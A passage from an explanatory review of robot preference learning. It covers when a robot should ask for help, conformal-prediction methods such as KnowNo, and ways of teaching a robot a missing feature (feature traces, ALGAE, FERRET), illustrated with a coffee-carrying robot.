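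The older method produced more efficient movements in the pouring task. Zurek and colleagues suggest this may be because it forced people towards the wrong goal and kept them from pouring.

In the unfamiliar tasks, participants rated all the methods poorly for understanding, ease and usefulness until the robot had learned the new intention from demonstrations. Handing back control stopped the robot from getting in the way, but people still had to do the whole job themselves. Zurek and colleagues also warn that a very unsteady operator with a familiar goal may look like someone doing something new, in which case the robot would withdraw its help from a person who badly needs it.

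The coffee robot can hand over control only if someone is ready to take it, which is not the case if its owner pushes the arm and then goes back to her newspaper.

### When a question is worth the interruption

For a robot that can ask, the choice comes down to comparing two costs. It should ask when

P(misaligned | signal) × cost of wrong learning > cost of asking.

The robot has to calculate the probability of misalignment from a signal such as β, combined with an outside estimate of how common misalignment is. If it calculates the value of a question using only its own hypotheses, it can be certain of a wrong one and assign no value to asking.

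Suppose that 10 percent of tasks involve an aspect the robot can't represent. The robot's check raises an alarm in 90 percent of those tasks and, by mistake, in 20 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 tasks, 100 involve such an aspect, and the check raises an alarm in 90 of them. It also raises a false alarm in 180 of the other 900. So 90 of the 270 alarms, or one in three, are correct. The check raises no alarm in the remaining 730 tasks, but 10 of these, or about 1.4 percent, involve an aspect the robot can't represent.

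If learning the wrong task is as bad as ten unnecessary questions, the robot should ask whenever the probability is above 10 percent. It should then ask after an alarm and stay quiet otherwise, even though two thirds of its questions will turn out to be needless. Whether the alarm is useful at all depends on the costs. This table gives the total cost over 1,000 tasks, counted in questions:

| Cost of learning one wrong task | Never ask | Ask after an alarm | Always ask |
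|---|---|---|---|
| 2 questions | 200 | 290 | 1,000 |
| 10 questions | 1,000 | 370 | 1,000 |
| 100 questions | 10,000 | 1,270 | 1,000 |

With this detector, the robot should ask only when the alarm goes off, as long as learning the wrong task is between 3 and 73 times as bad as asking a question. Below 3 it should never ask, and above 73 it should ask every time, because the 10 cases the detector misses would do too much harm.

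The rule assumes that the answer completely repairs the problem. However, the owner may misunderstand the question, or the robot may fail to learn what she explains. If only half of the questions lead to a repair, the expected benefit of asking is halved, and the robot should ask only when the probability of a problem exceeds 20 percent. In this example, it would still ask after an alarm. If only one question in four led to a repair, the threshold would rise to 40 percent, and the robot would not ask.

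The robot could also request a second demonstration before asking a question. If the check's errors are independent across demonstrations, a second alarm raises the probability of misalignment from 33 to 69 percent, and no second alarm lowers it to about 6 percent, which is below the 10 percent limit. But the errors may well not be independent, since people tend to repeat their mistakes. Guiding the robot's arm through the whole task may also be more trouble for the person than answering a question.

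The 10, 90 and 20 percent figures are invented. A designer can't yet use real numbers in this rule for β, because Bobu and colleagues report no rates of false or missed alarms.

### Mistakes nobody can undo

If learning the wrong task could scald someone, the harm is so severe that, under the rule, the robot should ask at almost any probability of being wrong. Small risks also accumulate. A robot with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding disaster on each task has only a 37 percent chance of getting through 1,000 tasks without one.

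Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied a learner that can ask a mentor what to do a limited number of times. Each round's payoff is the chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the learner tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. They proved that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking in a fixed share of rounds or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe.

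The result is more encouraging if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn and the learner can apply an answer from one situation to similar ones. Plaut and colleagues gave an algorithm for this case. As the number of rounds grows, the share of rounds in which the learner asks approaches zero, and so does its shortfall compared with the mentor. In 2025 they extended the approach to settings in which an action changes later situations, sometimes irreversibly.

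The coffee robot can misjudge which situations are similar. Suppose the mentor approves a path while the owner is sitting across the room, and the next day she sits right beside that path. A robot with no measure of her position can't tell the two situations apart, so it reuses yesterday's answer and doesn't ask. The proof that the learner can become independent applies only where it can distinguish situations well enough to know which answers carry over.

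### Thresholds with a guarantee

For robots that follow spoken or written instructions, conformal prediction is a more practical way to set a threshold. It uses labelled examples to choose the threshold and guarantees how often the right answer will be among those the robot is still considering. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses it in a system called KnowNo.

Suppose a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter. A language model generates four possible next steps, labelled A to D, and the system adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", labelled E. The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right. The probability it gives to each letter is that option's score, f.

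The cut-off comes from a calibration set of 400 earlier situations in which someone has marked the right option. For each of them, the robot computes 1 − f for the right option, which is large when the model thought the right answer unlikely. To include the right answer 85 percent of the time, it sorts these 400 numbers from smallest to largest and takes the 341st, called q̂. In a new situation, the prediction set contains every option with

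f ≥ 1 − q̂.

If q̂ is 0.85, the set includes every option with a score of at least 0.15. When the plastic bowl scores 0.55 and the metal bowl 0.30, both are in the set, so the robot asks which one the person means. When they score 0.90 and 0.05, only the plastic bowl is in the set, so the robot acts. It asks whenever the set doesn't contain exactly one option.

The guarantee follows from an argument about ranks. If the new situation comes from the same source as the 400 earlier ones, the number for its right option is equally likely to land anywhere in the sorted list, so the chance that it is no larger than the 341st is at least 341 in 401, or 85 percent. Ren and colleagues make the cut-off slightly stricter, so that the guarantee holds for 99 percent of the calibration sets one might draw. The guarantee holds even if the language model is poor, but a poor model produces larger sets, so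 the robot asks more often.

In an office kitchen, a real robot using KnowNo with Google's PaLM 2 model chose a right plan in 87 percent of trials and asked for help in 67 percent. Without help, its plans were right in 62 percent. A simpler method, which adds options until their scores reach a certain total, had to ask in 81 percent of trials to do as well as KnowNo. When the researchers tested only the planning, with GPT-3.5 instead of PaLM 2, KnowNo's plans were again right in 87 percent of trials, but it asked for help in 86 percent.

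In tasks with several steps, what the robot does first affects what it sees next. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrate on whole sequences, using the lowest score that any correct step received. A robot that sorted toy food by a simulated person's tastes planned correctly in 76 percent of trials, against a target of 75 percent. It asked for help at 58 percent of the steps and at least once in 92 percent of the trials.

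The guarantee holds only if new situations come from the same distribution as the calibration set and the person answers faithfully. The text given to the language model must also describe all the objects correctly, and the robot must be able to carry out the plan it chooses. The kitchen robot sometimes failed to carry out its plan, and completed the task in only 76 percent of trials. Labelling 400 single-step examples took about an hour and a half, and Ren and colleagues imagine that a home robot could collect such examples from its user.

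### Needless questions and wrong ones

A robot can meet its target and still ask unnecessary questions. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) therefore measures how often a robot asks when the instruction was already clear, and how often it is wrong when it acts without asking. The paper also points out that a robot may ask the wrong question. If someone wants a soda and the robot offers Coke, Sprite or an apple, earlier measures would count this as a success because the right drink is among the options.

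The method gives the language model worked examples to reason from. For each of 400 training tasks, people supply the valid options and the model explains why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the robot retrieves the three most similar examples, and the model reasons about the new case before it scores the options. About 100 examples were enough for satisfactory results.

They tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on household instructions chosen to raise safety problems. Both methods with a guarantee had a target of 85 percent:

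| Method | Success | Asks for help | Asks although the task is clear | Wrong when it doesn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | 84.5% | 77.5% | 51.3% | 35.3% |
| Introspective planning, with conformal prediction | 87.5% | 63.0% | 6.4% | 21.6% |
| Introspective planning, without it | 96.5% | 67.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% |

The last column is consistent with the guarantee because the 85 percent is an average over all tasks, including those in which the robot asks a person and gets the right answer. The guarantee doesn't cover how often the robot is right when it acts alone, so a designer who worries about confident mistakes has to measure them separately.

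The method without conformal prediction was best on nearly every measure, but it has no guarantee. Liang and colleagues leave closing this gap to future work. They also caution that their method can't tell different kinds of uncertainty apart, so using it in safety-critical systems could lead to unsafe behaviour.

More recently, researchers including Karli and colleagues and Podolinsky and colleagues have applied the same idea to the robot's movements instead of written plans. The limit that Podolinsky and colleagues set on false alarms often did not hold on new tasks. A robot in a home will often face situations unlike those in the calibration set, because people move the furniture and buy new things.

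### How many questions people will accept

The sorting robot that asked in 92 percent of trials met its target, but an owner who is asked that often might prefer to sort the food herself. Ren and colleagues and Liang and colleagues count questions but don't measure how people feel about them, so their results don't provide a value for the "cost of asking" in the decision rule. That value probably isn't constant. A question before the robot picks up the cup is probably less annoying than the same question halfway to the table, and the tenth question of the morning is more annoying than the first.

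Supervisors in the study by Hoque and colleagues got more done when robots timed their interruptions well, and participants in the study by Merker and colleagues were divided over questions that came with explanations, but neither result shows how much a question burdens the person. A robot that avoids asking also can't assume that its owner will step in, because people in the study by Wang and colleagues often withheld necessary corrections.

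One workable compromise is to let the owner set a limit on questions, as the supervisor does in the system of Hoque and colleagues. The robot should ask its questions where the probability of misalignment times the severity of a mistake is highest. It should be able to exceed the limit when someone could get hurt.

### An aspect nobody listed

KnowNo seems to offer what the coffee robot lacks, because it assigns some probability to option E, "none of the above". If E is in the prediction set and is the right answer, the person tells the robot what to do instead. The guarantee therefore covers cases where the language model did not list the right action.

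KnowNo's guarantee doesn't cover a task aspect that nobody considered. Its options are steps such as "put the cup on the table", and a separate controller chooses the cup's path. If the owner wants the cup kept away from her body, "put the cup on the table" is still the right option, so the robot can choose it with full confidence, count the task as a success and carry the coffee past her elbow. To prevent this, the options would have to include different paths, and whoever labelled the calibration set would have to mark the paths close to her body as wrong, which they would do only if they had thought of that aspect.

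Even if the labels were right, the robot could miss every unusual case and still meet the guarantee. Suppose an unlisted aspect matters in 5 percent of situations and the robot never detects it. If its prediction sets contain the right answer in 90 percent of the other situations, they contain it in 85.5 percent of all situations, which meets the target. A high score for E doesn't necessarily mean the robot has detected an unlisted aspect either, because Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 was biased towards the letters D and E whatever they stood for.

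A designer could apply conformal prediction to β instead. Suppose 19 people demonstrate preferences that the robot can represent, and the robot records its highest β for each demonstration. It raises an alarm only if a new demonstration has a lower β than all 19. If the new person also wants something the robot can represent, and teaches about as well as the others, her β is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the ranking, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 5 percent. This method requires no examples of missing aspects, so a designer can use it without knowing what is missing.

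The 19 demonstrations put no limit on missed alarms, though. To limit those, the designer would need demonstrations of missing aspects similar to the ones the robot will meet later. An owner who sits beside her laptop would produce a high β and pass the check, no matter how carefully the designer had set the threshold. The robot would then have no alarm, so it would ask about the missing aspect only if it sometimes asks without one.

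## Teaching the robot the missing aspect

If the alarm was right and the coffee robot has stopped to ask for help, it could request a few more demonstrations of the task. A neural network could then use the positions of everything in the room to learn a reward that isn't limited to speed, table and laptop. But as Bobu and Peng point out, people give demonstrations to teach a robot how to do a task, so they convey what matters in it only implicitly.

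*Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) explains why demonstrations are a poor way to teach a new aspect. A demonstration has to convey both which aspects matter and how the person trades them off. It contains little information about bad states, because an owner who dislikes having a cup moved past her chest won't demonstrate that movement. It also gives evidence about the path as a whole, not about which points along it are better than others. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of someone who demonstrates keeping a cup away from a laptop. From that one path, the robot could equally conclude that she likes curved movements.

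The robot could instead ask her to rate positions with numbers. Bobu and colleagues reject this because a network would need a very large number of ratings, and people are unreliable at quantifying their preferences.

### Feature traces

They propose the feature trace instead. When a push leaves β̂ below the threshold, the robot asks the person to guide it from a state where the missing aspect is strongly present to one where that aspect is absent. The owner holds the cup against her chest and leads it away until the distance feels comfortable. She repeats this in other directions and from other heights, because the method works best when the traces cover different parts of the space.

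Each trace begins in the kind of place the person wants the robot to avoid, so she should use an empty cup. Ngui and colleagues avoid the danger by collecting traces in extended reality, where people move a virtual robot.

The robot then trains a small network φ that turns a state, such as the positions of its joints and the objects around it, into a number between 0 and 1. The probability that the person treats the aspect as stronger in state s than in state s′ is

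P(s ≻ s′) = exp(φ(s)) / (exp(φ(s)) + exp(φ(s′))).

This has the same form as the Boltzmann model, so it tolerates an occasional wobble in the wrong direction. Training minimises the loss

L = −Σ log P(s ≻ s′) − ½ Σ log [P(s ≻ s′) · P(s′ ≻ s)].

The first sum runs over all pairs of states in the same trace, with s the earlier one, and trains φ to fall along the trace. A pair adds 0.69 to the loss if φ is equal for both states. It adds only 0.31 if φ is 1 for the earlier state and 0 for the later one, and 1.31 if those values are reversed. The second sum compares the starting states of different traces, and also compares their end states. It is smallest when all traces have the same starting value of φ and the same end value.

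A few traces provide a lot of training data. The traces in the main experiments had 39 states on average, and a trace of that length contains 741 pairs of states. Ten such traces give 7,410 pairs, plus 90 comparisons between starts and ends. If the person can't start a trace where the aspect is strongest or end it where the aspect is absent, she can rate the start and end states from 0 to 10.

After training the network, the robot adds φ to its features with a weight of zero. It then returns to the push that triggered the alarm, which its earlier features could not explain, and uses it as evidence of how much the owner cares about her distance from the cup. The robot updates the weight of φ and replans its path accordingly.

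### Ten traces or ten demonstrations

To test feature traces, Bobu and colleagues first had an expert teach six features to a real JACO arm. They measured each learned feature's error at 10,000 states, many of them far from the traces. The errors were much smaller than those of an untrained network and mostly fell as the expert gave more traces, up to ten. The hardest feature penalised passing between two objects, and the network learned only its general shape.

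The next experiment compared traces with end-to-end learning from demonstrations. In each of three tasks, the robot knew two features, one of them irrelevant, and lacked a third. The missing feature was distance to the laptop, height above the table or distance from the person, depending on the task. The end-to-end network received the known features as well as the raw positions. Its demonstrations averaged 61 states, which was longer than the traces.

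The reward learned with traces was closer to the true one for every amount of data Bobu and colleagues tried (p < 0.0001). The end-to-end reward didn't steadily improve with more demonstrations, and it depended heavily on which demonstrations the network received. Paths planned with the trace-based rewards also scored better under the true reward (p = 0.0001). But neither method had more than ten traces or demonstrations, and Bobu and colleagues accept that end-to-end learning might catch up with more data.

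The researchers also helped the networks by limiting their inputs. Spurious correlations made training difficult when the networks received both positions and orientations, so the researchers used only positions for some features and only orientations for others. A robot in a kitchen wouldn't know which to use for an aspect it has yet to learn.

Twelve people then taught the table, laptop and person features, with ten traces for each. Because of the pandemic, they moved a simulated arm with a cursor. Their features were much closer in quality to the expert's than to an untrained network's, and the remaining gap to the expert was not significant (p = 0.096). An expert's corrections then set the weights on these features. The resulting rewards were more accurate than end-to-end rewards, although the end-to-end network had learned from an expert's demonstrations on the real arm.

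The researchers told the 12 participants, all of whom had technical backgrounds, which feature to teach, so the study didn't test whether people can work out what the robot is missing. Bobu and colleagues think it fair to assume that someone who has just corrected a robot knows what she was correcting. That is plausible for distance from her body, but they acknowledge that she might not know how to teach something as abstract as comfort.

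In the 2022 study, Bobu and colleagues had people teach every feature from scratch before the robot learned any weights. This method usually beat end-to-end learning, but the results were less clear when novices taught the features in simulation. According to the 2024 review by Bobu and colleagues, well-taught features cut the error to a third of what end-to-end learning produced, while noisy features resulted in about the same error as end-to-end learning.

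### A language model proposes the aspect

Ten traces are a lot to ask of a person. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* describes ALGAE, a method in which a language model supplies the missing feature. The robot learns weights for the features it has and plans its best path. It then gives GPT-4o this path, the person's demonstration, a description of the task and the positions of the objects, and asks for one new feature that explains the difference between the path and the demonstration. GPT-4o also writes the code to compute the feature. The robot learns the weights again and repeats the process if its new path is still too far from the demonstration.

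The researchers tested ALGAE on a simulated JACO arm carrying coffee, with one preference missing from the robot's features at a time. After training, they changed the location of whatever the preference concerned, to see whether the robot had learned the aspect itself. A score of 1 corresponds to the best path under the true reward and 0 to the worst:

| Method | Away from laptop | Close to table | Cup upright | Away from person |
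|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALGAE | 0.93 | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Language model proposes features and weights | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Language model proposes all features at once | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Learning from the raw state | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.44 |
| Random path | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.38 |

ALGAE did far better than the other methods on the laptop feature. On distance from a person, the feature the coffee robot lacks, it did no better than a language model used to guess both features and weights from the task description. Each result comes from only three random seeds, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

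When two features were missing, the reward improved with each round. The researchers also tested ALGAE on Spot, a walking robot with an arm, using three demonstrations per task. In a cluttered room, ALGAE outperformed the language model that guessed features and weights by more than it had in simulation. The language model's rewards included the robot's position relative to every object in the scene, whether or not it mattered.

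The missing aspect was easy to find in the coffee test because the prompt listed the coordinates of only two objects, the person and the laptop, and mentioned that the cup was fragile and might slip. A real kitchen contains many more candidates. ALGAE also can't tell a missing aspect from a clumsy demonstration, because in both cases the robot's path differs from the person's. If the owner's hand slipped, GPT-4o would probably still propose a plausible feature. The researchers acknowledge that the method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants. The robot could reduce this risk by asking the owner to confirm the proposed feature before adding it.

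### Moving the objects instead of the robot

A person can't express some preferences by moving the robot's arm. Ngui and colleagues point out that if she wants the robot to keep a cup away from her laptop, pushing the arm doesn't change the distance between the cup and the laptop. Their method, FERRET, replays the robot's motion unchanged while the person rearranges the scene until the motion becomes acceptable. The changing scenes form a feature trace.

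So that the network can learn from such a trace, FERRET's relational model describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, its distance, its type and attributes such as "open" or "fragile". Moving a laptop ten centimetres to the left therefore changes the inputs in the same way as moving the hand ten centimetres to the right, and the model can learn from either. In two other versions, the scene is represented as a graph and the network itself computes the relations between objects.

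Ngui and colleagues compared these models with the original feature-trace network in simulation. When the task was only to avoid a laptop, all of them learned the feature from robot traces, but only the relational model also learned it consistently from scene edits. The graph models marked too wide an area as forbidden. The relational model could also distinguish the laptop from a cup beside it when it learned from scene edits, but not when it learned from robot traces.

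In the last test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only while carrying an open cup. The researchers gave it robot traces with an open cup and an equal number of "no preference" traces with a closed one. The original network had no input for whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph models came close to zero error for the closed cup, which may mean they are better at learning preferences that depend on an object's attributes.

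Feature traces, ALGAE and FERRET can build a new aspect only from what the robot already records. The trace network needs the owner's position among its inputs, GPT-4o needs it in the description, and FERRET needs the owner in its list of objects. If the robot doesn't track her, ten perfect traces might teach it to avoid the corner where she was sitting.

### When the person finds the gap

The owner might notice the missing aspect before the robot does if she could see what it measures. In the 2024 review, Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot could show people examples labelled with its learned representation. Suppose it shows her two pictures with the cup at the same height and distance from the laptop, but close to her elbow in one and a metre away in the other. If the labels are identical, she can see that the robot doesn't measure her distance from the cup. Choosing such pictures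 is hard, because a robot that doesn't measure this distance has no basis for picking that pair.

Bobu and Peng suggest that a robot could also show its intended behaviour in simulation, or describe it in words, before it is used. But people often can't tell from behaviour alone what a robot has failed to learn, and in the study by Merker and colleagues, watching the robot first didn't improve people's teaching.

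In *Diagnosis, Feedback, Adaptation*, Peng, Netanyahu and colleagues (2023) therefore show people what change would have let the robot succeed. In their example, a robot trained on ceramic and metal mugs crashes when its owner asks for a glass one. She demonstrates the right behaviour once. A program then edits the scene to find the smallest change that would have made the robot act as she did, such as making the mug ceramic. It shows her this counterfactual demonstration and asks whether the material should matter. If she says no, the program copies her demonstration into scenes with other materials and retrains the robot on them.

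In a pilot study, five people tried to identify the causes of failures without this help, and none did better than chance. The main study had 20 participants and 12 tasks, set in two simple navigation worlds and a simulated arm task. Counterfactuals made people significantly more accurate in all three settings (p < 0.001), most of all in the arm task, which had by far the most possible causes. Participants correctly rejected the counterfactual 79 percent of the time when the changed property mattered to their assigned goal.

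Some of the improvement may have another cause. Peng and colleagues call the study between-subjects, but they also describe showing the failure first, then the counterfactual, and asking the same questions each time. If the same people answered twice, the repetition alone could have improved their answers. The demonstrations used for the counterfactuals also came from an ideal demonstrator, not from the participants.

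The mug robot reacts to something its owner doesn't care about, which is the opposite of the coffee robot's problem. But a designer could adapt the idea to the coffee robot by moving the owner's chair in the edited scene and checking whether the robot's planned path changes. If the path never changes, the robot is ignoring where she sits. This test requires someone to include her position among the things the program can edit. Peng and colleagues likewise assume a known set of possible changes.

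### Checking that the repair worked

The same test could show whether a repair has worked. After the owner provides her traces, the robot can plan paths for scenes where she sits somewhere else, and she can check whether the cup still stays away from her.

Researchers usually check whether a robot has learned a missing aspect by comparing the result with an answer they already know. Bobu and colleagues compared each learned feature with the true one, and ALGAE used the true features to decide when to stop adding new ones. Neither is possible in a home, so the ALGAE paper suggests that, ideally, a person should judge whether the robot now behaves as she wants.

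The robot can do part of the checking itself by recomputing β̂ for the original push, which should now be high. This would be an extra step, because the published procedure updates the feature's weight right after learning the feature. The check would catch a feature that has nothing to do with the push, but a feature that marks the owner's usual corner of the kitchen could pass.

A stricter check would be to leave two of the ten traces out of training. A good feature should put nearly all pairs of states in those traces in the right order, while a useless one would get about half right. But if she sat in the same chair for all ten, the corner feature would pass this test as well, so at least one of the traces left out should come from a different arrangement of the room.

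The person's confidence may also indicate whether the robot has learned correctly. In the user study by Bobu and colleagues, participants who taught all three features better than average were more certain that the robot had learned correctly, even before they saw pictures of the result (p = 0.001). After seeing the pictures, participants tended to be more convinced that they had taught well. The study had only 12 participants, all technically trained, so it is weak evidence that an ordinary owner would notice a bad feature.

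### What a growing list costs

The robot stores whatever it learns from the traces, so its list of features grows with each repair and with each false alarm that leads to new teaching. With a longer list, the accidental explanations that Lourenço and colleagues warn about make the next missing aspect harder to detect.

The alignment measure in the 2024 review accounts for this with a penalty λ for each dimension. Suppose λ is 1 and the robot's features reproduce the person's representation with an error of 12. A new feature that reduces the error to 5 improves alignment by 6. A second feature that measures almost the same thing leaves the error at 5 and lowers alignment by 1.

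ALGAE's results suggest how much irrelevant features can hurt performance. For the laptop, ALGAE scored 0.93 by adding features one at a time, while letting the language model propose them all at once scored 0.54. The researchers attribute the difference largely to irrelevant features. The gap was much smaller for keeping the cup upright, since the robot can do that while also pursuing other aims. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of irrelevant features, though, because only ALGAE's language model had seen a demonstration.

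Bobu and Peng suggest that the robot keep all its features but use only those relevant to the current task, chosen by an algorithm or by the person. The robot could then use distance from the owner's body when it carries soup and ignore it when it stacks plates in an empty kitchen. If the selection leaves out something that matters, the robot can check its stored features before asking for new traces. The experiments with feature traces and ALGAE recovered at most two missing features in any one task, so they give little idea of how well this would work after a year in a kitchen.
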